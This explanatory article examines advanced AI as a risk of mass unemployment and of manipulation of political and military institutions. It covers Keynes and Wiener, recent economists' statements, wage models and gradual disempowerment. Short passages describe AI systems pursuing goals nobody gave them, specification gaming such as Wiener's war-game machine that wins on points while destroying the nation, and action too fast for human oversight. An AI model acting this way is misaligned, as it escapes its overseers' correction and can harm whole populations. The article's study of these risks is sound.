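# Mass Unemployment and the Manipulation of Political and Military Institutions as Risks from Advanced AI

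## The two risks and where the worry comes from

Economists, political scientists and AI researchers fear that advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most paid work, could lead to mass unemployment and the manipulation of political and military institutions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stricter term for AI that can do all economically valuable work. Mass unemployment would occur if machines took over work faster than people found other ways to earn a living. Manipulation would occur if a small group of people, or the AI systems themselves, gained improper power over voters, officials, governments or armed forces. Both worries arise because employers and rulers have so far needed large numbers of people, and machines that do the work could end that need.

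### Joblessness, wages and the labour share

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines take over work faster than displaced workers find other jobs. Machines can eliminate thousands of jobs a month without causing lasting unemployment if people find new jobs as quickly as they lose old ones. Public statements about AI most often use the word "displacement", which covers only the loss of the old job.

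Wages can fall even if everybody stays in work. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, gave an example in an interview with Curran (2026). Waymo's driverless taxis replace human drivers, but when a taxi door gets stuck, the company puts out an online bid and somebody earns $20 for closing it. A former driver who now closes doors still counts as employed, but is much poorer. Johnson expects a "net loss of good jobs" of roughly this sort rather than mass unemployment, which he thinks the American economy produces only in something like the Great Depression.

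The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. It can fall even while pay rises. Suppose workers receive 60 out of 100 units of income. Income then doubles to 200, nobody loses a job, and wages rise by half. Workers now receive 90 out of 200, so their share has dropped from 60% to 45% even though each of them can buy more. Capital owners' income has meanwhile risen from 40 units to 110, which matters for the second risk because money buys political influence.

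### What "manipulation" covers

Writers use "manipulation of political and military institutions" to mean at least three different dangers. One is that AI changes what citizens or officials believe. A chatbot might change voters' minds, or a series of slanted briefings might mislead a minister. The institution still works as designed, in that officials count the votes and soldiers obey lawful orders, but the people making the decisions have been misled.

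A small group could also capture political and military institutions without changing anybody's mind. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to use force, clerks to keep the files and officers to pass on orders, and any of them might refuse. AI systems could take over these jobs. Power concentration is the general term for a small group gaining control over the economy, the state or the armed forces in a way that others cannot check. Its most abrupt form is an AI-enabled coup, in which the group seizes the state illegitimately and uses AI in place of human helpers.

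AI systems might also steer political or military decisions without anyone planning it. A system could pursue a goal nobody gave it or interpret its assigned goal too literally. Officials could also fall into the habit of approving whatever the system recommends.

Evidence for one of these dangers does little to establish the others. For example, an experiment in which a chatbot shifts opinions on taxation does not show whether a general could do without his troops. The remedies can also conflict, since an AI system that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to steer decisions on its own but more useful to an owner who is planning a coup.

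### Catastrophic harm and existential catastrophe

In a 2002 paper on human extinction scenarios, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Under both definitions, humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe without dying out.

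Catastrophic harm is very large harm from which humanity could recover. Permanence, rather than the number of victims, separates existential harm from it. Twenty years of unemployment at Depression levels would be catastrophic, but not existential unless it led to something irreversible. The same is true of a dictatorship that falls after forty years. If machine police and soldiers made a dictatorship practically impossible to overthrow, that would be lock-in, a political or social order that nobody can reverse. It could meet Ord's definition of existential catastrophe even if everyone were still alive. Researchers disagree about how likely either risk is to become existential.

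### From Keynes to the Triple Revolution

John Maynard Keynes gave technological unemployment its standard definition in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Depression was setting in. He meant unemployment that arises because we find ways of saving labour faster than we find new uses for it. Keynes thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the accustomed human effort within his own lifetime, but he called the resulting joblessness "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that people in the progressive countries would live four to eight times better in a century, and that a fifteen-hour week could spread the remaining work around. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that Keynes distinguished this kind of unemployment from the kind that slumps cause. It is still hard to tell which kind is behind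 a rise in unemployment today.

Much of the argument since then has been about the word "temporary". Anton Korinek is a University of Virginia economist who has since gone on leave to work at the AI company Anthropic. In *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, he says that governments built the social safety net to carry people over passing shocks, and that this shock might be more permanent.

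Keynes feared that people bred to strive would not know what to do once freed from work, but he did not discuss who would own the machines. That question was taken up by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. When a large industrial corporation asked him for advice on automatic control, he refused and wrote instead to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union. Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, described a cheap, fast computer that would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, move shafts in response, and check their position with more sensors. He wrote that such equipment would lead to "the factory without employees". He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if war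 forced industry to replace mobilised workers.

Wiener also argued that workers who compete with slaves, human or mechanical, must accept the conditions of slaves. This is a claim about wages, which could fall even if every worker kept a job. He proposed that Reuther's union either help to build the machines and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea altogether, and he promised to back either choice. Some fifteen years after his book *Cybernetics*, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener described unemployment from automation as "no longer conjectural". He was right about particular workers. According to a history quoted in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. But the same essay finds that automation did not raise unemployment across the whole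 economy by nearly as much.

The fear of machines in government is just as old. In December 1948, weeks after *Cybernetics* came out, a Dominican friar named Dubarle reviewed it in *Le Monde* under a headline about progress towards a "machine à gouverner", or machine for governing (Triclot, *La machine à gouverner*, 2010).

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a military version of this worry. Programs that learned from their own games could already beat their programmers at checkers after ten to twenty hours of training. Wiener thought it quite possible that somebody would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, which need rules for scoring a victory. If those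 rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins on points but destroys the nation.

Human supervision might not help, because the machine could act too fast for its operators to understand a mistake before it was too late to correct. Wiener compared this with a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Nobody intends the harm in either case. The learning machines that Wiener could cite played checkers and chess, so his article explains how such a failure could happen in war but gives no indication of how often it would.

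A memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson then addressed both jobs and weapons. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) included the chemist Linus Pauling, the poverty writer Michael Harrington and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who agreed "though not entirely so". The three revolutions were "cybernation" (the computer combined with self-regulating machinery), nuclear weapons that could obliterate civilisation but not win a war, and the worldwide demand for human rights.

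The committee argued that most people get their income through a job, but cybernated production needs less and less labour. In its account, displaced workers fall back on minimal welfare payments and buy little, so firms sell less and lay off more people, while machines that could supply everyone stand partly idle. It proposed an adequate income for every individual and family as a matter of right, together with public works, a larger education system and government licensing to regulate the speed of cybernation. It warned that market forces alone would bring misery and "perhaps political chaos".

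As evidence, they cited official unemployment of at least 5.5% throughout the early 1960s, teenage unemployment of about 15%, and output per hour growing more than 3.5% a year. They estimated that over eight million Americans wanted work and had none, twice the official count. These figures fit their theory, but they also fit the conventional theory that the government had let demand run too low, and a few years of data were not enough to show which was right.

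A footnote to the memorandum has held up better than its statistics. In it, two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, rejected the transitional programme because they expected machines to fill the new job openings as well as the old ones. Earlier automation mostly did not fill the new openings, but advanced AI, by definition, could.

The memorandum's military revolution was about nuclear weapons, and the committee did not suggest that computers would command them. It connected arms to jobs through military and space spending, which directly employed six to eight million people, many of whom would lose their jobs if that spending were cut. The White House replied politely and referred to measures already under way, including the commission on automation that Johnson (1964), in *Letter to the President of the Senate*, had proposed two weeks before the committee wrote.

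### The 2023 pause letter and the 2026 statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, which shows 31,810 signatures, asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. It raised manipulation, unemployment and loss of control in a single paragraph, but did not explain how one might lead to another or which was worst. It also called for well-funded institutions to deal with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". A critical response, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*,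 accepted misinformation, effects on labour and safety as risks, but objected to how the letter framed them.

The economists' four-sentence statement of 13 July 2026, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), is narrower and does not mention elections or armies. Its organisers are Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The signers state that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and big gains in living standards as an opportunity. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now, both to understand the economics and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing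 people.

More than 200 people had signed by the day of publication, including 16 Nobel laureates and, according to *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later the number was approaching 2,000. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman on the left, and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. The organisers got that breadth by keeping the text vague. It has so many "mays" and "coulds" that signing it commits a person to little more than taking the possibility seriously. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution mocked the idea that policymakers should act before they know what they are doing. The economist Mordecai Kurz signed, but told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that the statement was too weak because it set out no principle for governments to follow. Smith (2026),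 in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, declined to endorse policies that the organisers had yet to specify.

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson were the names that drew the most comment. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* presented them as sceptics who had long played down the threat to jobs, which is fair in Acemoglu's case. Before his 2024 Nobel prize he had forecast a slight rise in productivity and a continuing need for human labour, and as late as May 2026, Digital Today reported, he said that his view had not changed much. By July he was telling Guggenheim that the acceleration of AI agents around the turn of the year had surprised him. He still thought it unrealistic that AI would do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, but he was sure that it could do 10% of jobs within ten years. Guggenheim's summary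 calls this 10% "job displacement", which is a stronger claim, because employers may keep people in jobs that AI could do.

Acemoglu also influenced the wording. Smith quotes him as saying that he could not have signed the first version, and that he wholeheartedly agreed with the ending, on steering AI to complement people, which he had advocated for over a decade. So although he had shifted his view of how fast AI is improving, the organisers also came closer to his view of what to do about it.

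A change in Johnson's position is harder to find. In April, three months before the statement, he was already telling Curran that many good jobs would disappear. The MIT Stone Center's *‘Nobody needs as many white-collar workers as they used to’* (2026) records a June interview with him in the Financial Times, which used that remark of his as the headline. His doubts about mass unemployment are compatible with signing the statement, because displaced workers can end up in worse jobs rather than unemployed.

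Acemoglu and Johnson both connect the labour market to politics, although the statement does not. Acemoglu asked in an interview with Fortune (2026) what would happen to democracy if 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find work. Johnson told Curran that wealth and power were concentrating among people who do not want constraints, and that he expected a struggle over democratic control.

### Kinds of evidence

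These warnings mix forecasts, proposed mechanisms and observations, and each needs a different sort of test.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Economic models | If AI could do most work, what would happen to wages, jobs and the labour share under stated assumptions? |
| Arguments about institutions | Why have governments and armies depended on ordinary people, and what might follow if they no longer did? |
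| History | What did earlier machines do to employment, voting and unrest? |
| Employment data | Have hiring and employment changed so far in the occupations where AI can do most of the work? |
| Experiments | Can AI change political views, by how much and for how long? |
| Simulations | What do AI models do when researchers put them in command of a state in an invented crisis? |
| Recorded uses | Who has already used AI in elections, surveillance and war, and with what effect? |
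| Expert judgement | How likely do informed people think these outcomes are, and how widely do they disagree? |

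## Economic models of wages and jobs when AI can do most work

Economists study how AI could affect pay by writing simplified economies as equations. These models cannot predict whether AI will ever do most paid work, but they show which assumptions determine what happens if it does. In most models of full automation, the share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero. The results for wages vary more, and wages can rise, stagnate or collapse depending on what else is scarce and how fast machines take over the work.

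### The task model

Most of these models build on the task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks and assumes firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Suppose software can now check insurance claims. The clerks who checked them then compete for tasks that machines cannot do, which pushes wages down (the displacement effect). But insurance also gets cheaper, so customers have more to spend and firms need more of the work that only people do, which pushes wages up (the productivity effect). New tasks for people may also appear, such as settling disputes over the software's decisions.

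The net effect on wages can be positive or negative because the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, output per worker has to rise by a third to keep the average wage the same. Economists call automation "so-so" when it replaces many people but barely raises output, and this is the kind that cuts wages.

Wages can also rise as labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, proved that the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the actual share is above that wage-maximising share, a lower share goes with higher pay. They estimated that the United States and eleven other rich countries are all in this position, and that a 1% fall in the American labour share raises the average wage by 2.4%. They also estimated that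 the falling share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

This is weak reassurance about advanced AI. Their regression explains only 23% of the variation in the American data, and they assume competitive markets. If the labour share falls because firms gain market power, they expect wages to fall too. The estimates also describe only small movements from today's share. In their proof, with capital per worker held fixed, a labour share of zero means a wage of zero, so wages can't keep rising as the share falls towards zero.

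Wages and the labour share also depend on how easily machines can replace people. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share if people and AI are fairly good substitutes, but it lowers the wage only if they are even closer substitutes. New tasks can offset part of the loss. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% with no new tasks and at about 60% when new tasks balance automation. That simulation assumes that the new tasks need people, which may not be true with advanced AI.

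### Korinek and Suh: automation racing capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) extend the task model to the case where no work remains that only people can do. They break work into very small steps, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank the steps by how much computation a machine needs for them. As computing improves, machines can do more demanding steps, leaving fewer that only people can do. Korinek and Suh do not expect new kinds of work to keep wages from falling, because new jobs would combine the same small steps in different ways. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of choosing an aim, writing, reading and judging the result.

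Production needs every step, so workers are valuable as long as the steps only humans can do limit output. Automation spreads the available machines over more steps and concentrates workers in fewer, until labour is no longer scarce. This happens when Φ/(1−Φ) reaches K/L, where Φ is the share of steps that machines can do, K is the capital stock and L is the number of workers. After that, an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital, and the wage falls to the return on capital.

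In their starting values, machines can already do 61% of steps and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker, which puts the threshold at 4.6/5.6, or 82% of steps. If nobody adds any capital, the formulas give a wage of 1.40 at the start, 1.17 when machines can do 70% of steps, 0.62 at 80%, and 0.50 from 82% onwards. The wage falls by nearly two thirds between the start and the threshold, while output rises by almost a third, from 2.1 to 2.8.

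Investment has the opposite effect, because more capital per worker makes labor scarce again. Suppose some steps always require humans, but these steps dwindle by a fixed percentage every year. With the same parameter values, wages in this model grow forever if that rate is below 18%, and grow fastest at 9%, so workers gain from fairly rapid automation. Above 18%, automation outpaces capital accumulation and wages collapse permanently.

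Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Human-only steps dwindle by 1% a year and never run out | Rise indefinitely, roughly in line with output | Grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Growth settles at 18% a year |
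| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse around year 3 | Takes off earlier |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of hard steps | Collapse early, start recovering around year 9 | Grows throughout as capital builds up |

The dates are much less informative than they look because they are inputs to the model. Korinek and Suh took the 20 and 5 years from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. The years count from the start of each scenario, whenever that is. The order of events is more useful. In the model, wages collapse before machines can do everything, and they can recover if some work is still left for humans.

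The results depend heavily on other assumptions. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce by year 25. Automating research has the opposite effect because faster technical progress raises the return to everything, including labour. Korinek and Suh also modelled a government holding back automation from year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario. Wages then grew exponentially instead of collapsing, but the country eventually gave up almost all of its potential output.

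### Restrepo's cap on wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes AGI exists and asks where the economy ends up. Restrepo is a Yale economist who helped develop the task model and sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. He defines AGI as knowing how to use compute to do any kind of work, including physical work if the compute is combined with energy and machinery. This may be too expensive to do everywhere.

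The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 10, then two people and 30 units of compute complete 2 + 3 = 5 units of work.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand or become more valuable for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay the same size without limiting growth. His examples of bottlenecks are producing food and energy, logistics and security. Hospitality, literature and (he suggests) academic economics may be supplementary. The number of people is roughly fixed while compute keeps growing. If people alone did some type of bottleneck work, it would hold back growth and its price would rise until it was worth automating. Compute therefore ends up doing at least part of every type of bottleneck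 work.

The rest takes a few lines of algebra. Take the case where all work is bottleneck work, and multiply the equation by α to get αX = αL + Q. One unit of human work is now interchangeable with α units of compute, so the whole economy has Q + ΣαL to spend, where Σ means adding up over all kinds of work. With constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), total output is proportional to that sum:

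Y = A(Q + ΣαL)

Here A is the output from one more unit of compute. Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other's value, so each extra computer makes workers more productive. Once compute can do every bottleneck task, their contributions to output add together instead.

An extra worker saves α units of compute, each worth A, so the worker earns Aα. If the compute to replace an hour of bookkeeping rents for $6, nobody will pay a bookkeeper more than $6 an hour. Supplementary work that stays with people pays less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate it. A settles at a constant, so wages stop growing while output grows with compute, and labour's share of income tends to zero. If compute also does science, technical progress raises A and wages rise with it, but labour's share still tends to zero.

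Restrepo also finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always separate from the rest of the economy and produce things as they did before AGI, so in a competitive market they must earn at least what they would earn by doing that.

The apparent contradiction with Korinek and Suh arises because the two models make different comparisons. Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no compute at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 0.50 with no automation, rises to 1.40 under partial automation, and falls back to 0.50 under full automation. AGI could therefore leave workers no worse paid than in a world without machines, but far worse paid than they are now. In *Discussion*, the formal response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) likewise object that moving from today's partial automation to full automation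 might not benefit workers. Restrepo's guarantee also applies only to the average, so a radiographer whose scarce skill becomes cheap to copy can lose heavily while the average rises.

### When the bound would bite

In Restrepo's model the labour share cannot exceed human compute divided by human compute plus Q. Restrepo puts the human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second (elsewhere in the chapter the lower figure is 10¹⁶). Eight billion people therefore amount to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. The maximum labour share is then:

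| Total compute, operations per second | If a brain does 10¹⁵ | If a brain does 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (Restrepo's current figure) | 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.08% | 44% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.0008% | 0.8% |

When total compute is 10²¹, the bound is too high to matter. American workers received 58% of national income in 2019, and the bound falls below that share only when total compute reaches about 6 × 10²⁴, using the low estimate of the brain's compute, or 6 × 10²⁷, using the high one.

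Compute has already outgrown Restrepo's figure. The world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 15 million Nvidia H100 processors in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second, so the total is about 3 × 10²² operations per second. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the total kept doubling at that pace, the bound would fall below 58% sometime between 2031 and 2039. But spending may not keep up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

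Crossing that line also would not make the labour share fall on schedule. The bound assumes that people already know how to do every kind of work with compute, and that an AI system needs about as many operations as a brain does. An efficient system would need fewer, which would shrink the human side of the fraction without any new chips, while an inefficient one would need far more. The calculation shows that hardware limits alone are unlikely to protect the labour share for many decades if growth continues near its recent rate.

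### Comparative advantage

The best-known objection is that people will always have something to sell. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at everything. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

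In Smith's AI example, a fixed amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 an hour. It still makes sense to leave the medical work to the human, because each hour the compute spent on it would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

Workers in Restrepo's model also earn the value of the compute they free for other uses, so their wages never reach zero. But Smith expects that value to rise without limit, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI. In Restrepo's model, the value never rises as compute grows, because once compute can do all the bottleneck work, each additional unit is worth no more than the last. Smith's claim therefore requires a further assumption, such as continuing technical progress.

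Restrepo also compares people and AI to two trading countries, with AI as the much larger one. In that case, the efficient outcome is for the larger country to produce both goods and set their prices, rather than for each country to specialise in one.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) adds that the principle of comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but not how much each will gain next year. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that the principle does not predict the level of wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

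Smith largely concedes this. In his 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he stresses that he only ever said good jobs were possible, and only if something limits AI without limiting people. Compute is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. He now favours some restriction on how much energy and land data centres can use.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) explains what happens if the condition fails. If output depends on labour, capital and a fixed amount of land, and land earns 10% of income, then doubling both labour and capital cuts the wage by about 7%, and ten doublings cut it in half. If AI systems count as labour, ten doublings might not take long. In a purely human economy, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because workers would die and the shortage of labour would push wages back up. AI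 systems may cost less to run than a person costs to feed, in which case wages could stay below subsistence.

Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are his personal guesses, not results from the model. He expects technical progress to keep wages up for many years before any such fall. He does not predict starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

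A related objection, that the amount of work is not fixed, is correct but doesn't address Barnett's worry, which is about pay. People can nearly always find work if they are willing to do it for almost nothing.

### Human service and physical work

Customers may want a person for some work even if a machine does it better. Korinek lists eight reasons why demand for human workers could last. He thinks four will probably fade: slow adoption, know-how that nobody has written down, distrust of machines, and laws that require a human. The other four are more fundamental: the wish for authentic human contact, the appeal of watching human athletes and performers, religion, and the need for people to judge whether AI behaves as people want. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs" of this kind, such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even when machines could technically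 do every job.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if a tireless system that knew you perfectly were always available, and he treats the preference for a human as a high α that enough compute can overcome. Thompson and colleagues reply that no amount of compute can replace an athlete if people pay to see a human struggle, so the cap on the athlete's wage disappears.

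They also point out that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services such as health care, education and entertainment, which contradicts Restrepo's assumption that everything scales up in proportion. This objection is serious because the labour share would not go to zero if people spent a constant share of a growing income on services that only humans can provide. But such services might employ few people at high pay, as sport does today.

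Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect verifying AI output to be the work that stays scarce. The cost of producing that output is falling quickly, but the cost of human verification can't fall as far because it takes people's time, so firms would pay well for people who can certify the output and accept liability for it. They also think the supply of such people could run out, because experts learn by doing the junior work that AI takes first. Their conclusion depends on AI being bad at checking AI. In Restrepo's model, verification is another kind of work with its own α.

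Physical work may take longer to automate because movement and perception require so much computation, an observation known in robotics as Moravec's paradox. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, splits the economy in Restrepo's model into equal cognitive and physical halves and assumes that automating physical work takes ten million times as much computation. In this version, machines take over the cognitive half after 11.5 years and the labour share falls to 50%. It stays there until machines can also do the physical half, after about 92 years, and reaches zero by year 100.

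Bara's dates are too unreliable to use. His model economy has all the world's AI compute but only about 500,000 full-time workers, and its compute grows by 22% a year, far more slowly than Epoch AI reports. The 50% is also an input, the weight he gave to physical work. But he is right that expensive physical work delays the collapse of the labour share, and that only work machines can never do, or a permanent ceiling on compute, prevents it.

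### How low wages turn into unemployment

Neither Korinek and Suh's model nor Restrepo's includes unemployment. In both, wages fall until employers want to hire everybody, so a collapse in demand for labour leads to very low wages rather than unemployment. Real labour markets have several features that stop wages from falling that far.

A minimum wage is the simplest reason AI could leave people unemployed rather than just lower their pay. If the compute to replace an hour of translation costs $4 and the legal minimum is $12, nobody hires the translator. Benefits have a similar effect on workers, since few people will take a job that pays less than they would receive without it. Employers may also refuse to cut pay because well-paid staff work harder and leave less often, so they cut jobs instead. Economists call this mechanism efficiency wages. Korinek and Stiglitz identified it as one of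 two main routes to technological unemployment in their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. The other is the transition itself, since moving and retraining take time.

The level of unemployment therefore depends partly on policy choices. In a country with no wage floor and meagre benefits, wages could collapse while almost everyone stayed in work, whereas a country with generous protections could have mass unemployment but less poverty.

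Average pay among people in work could also hide job losses. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy in which a person does a job as long as at least one of its core tasks requires a human. Near full automation, the number of such jobs shrinks, but pay in those that remain can hold steady or even rise. In the model, workers' savings help fund investment, so automation that cuts labour income too quickly can undermine its own funding. This could slow automation, at least until the income from machines is enough to finance more machines.

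Long-run models are least useful for predicting the transition, the period that matters most to people working now. Restrepo describes two extreme paths. If compute is the main constraint, firms automate each task only when doing so is worth the compute, and total wages rise smoothly, though wages in particular occupations fall temporarily. If algorithms are the main constraint, workers in an occupation may earn a large premium for years because nobody can automate its last task, then lose that premium all at once when somebody does. Both paths lead to the same end point, so knowing it does not help predict which path the economy will take.

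The transition could also be slow. Thompson and colleagues cite a study estimating that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Korinek and Suh model an economy with a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so its gains as an investor exceed its losses in wages. Most real households own far too little capital for investment gains to make up for lost wages. Korinek argues that a small share of the extra output would be enough to compensate workers, and Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. Either plan would need a government able and willing to take the money from the owners of compute.

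## Why governments and armies that no longer need people could escape their control

Governments share wealth with their people today partly because voters can remove them and many politicians believe they owe the public something. Rulers also need people to produce the country's income, pay taxes, carry out decisions and fight, which lets people bargain by striking, resigning or refusing orders.

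Advanced AI could take over all of these roles. Some researchers expect governments to lose interest in their people gradually, without anybody planning it. Others fear an AI-enabled coup. The gradual change depends on AI replacing most workers, but a coup could happen while nearly everyone still has a job, because a plotter needs only enough machines to control a capital city.

### Gradual disempowerment

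*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever plots against them. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, trained and fairly cooperative even when nobody is steering. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because we have never seen an institution without it.

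Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers get their money by working, so firms have a reason to sell what workers want. If wages dwindle, firms will cater to whoever has money instead, who might be the owners of AI, or automated firms buying chips, energy and land from one another. A manager who wants people to keep making the firm's decisions may lose business to a competitor whose AI decides faster.

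The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to material could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so the example shows that models can pick up a pattern from one another, but not that a harmful culture could survive without people.

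States depend on people for money, force and administration. A government that relies on income tax benefits from having educated, productive citizens. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, so a government that mistreats their families risks disobedience. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. Governments would have ordinary reasons to give each of these jobs to AI, such as keeping up with rival states that are doing the same, saving money, and avoiding employees who might take bribes or build their own followings.

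Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state repair the damage to the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would only shift the burden. Citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it for money, so the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Whether either would count as an existential catastrophe is a separate question. Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms that could lead to these outcomes and illustrate them with history, but they do not estimate how quickly this would happen or how likely it is.

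### The intelligence curse

Oil states, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test because their governments already get much of their revenue from something other than their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. Oil weakens the financial reason, since a ruler funded by oil gains little from building schools. AGI would have a similar effect, because it takes enormous capital to build, a few companies and states would control it, and it would earn money without many workers.

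Drago and Laine expect AGI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and guard its wells. Oil also runs out, which gives countries such as Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI would keep improving.

In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe a large body of research that links oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. But oil states differ greatly. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell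 from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also uses the oil analogy, but it lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

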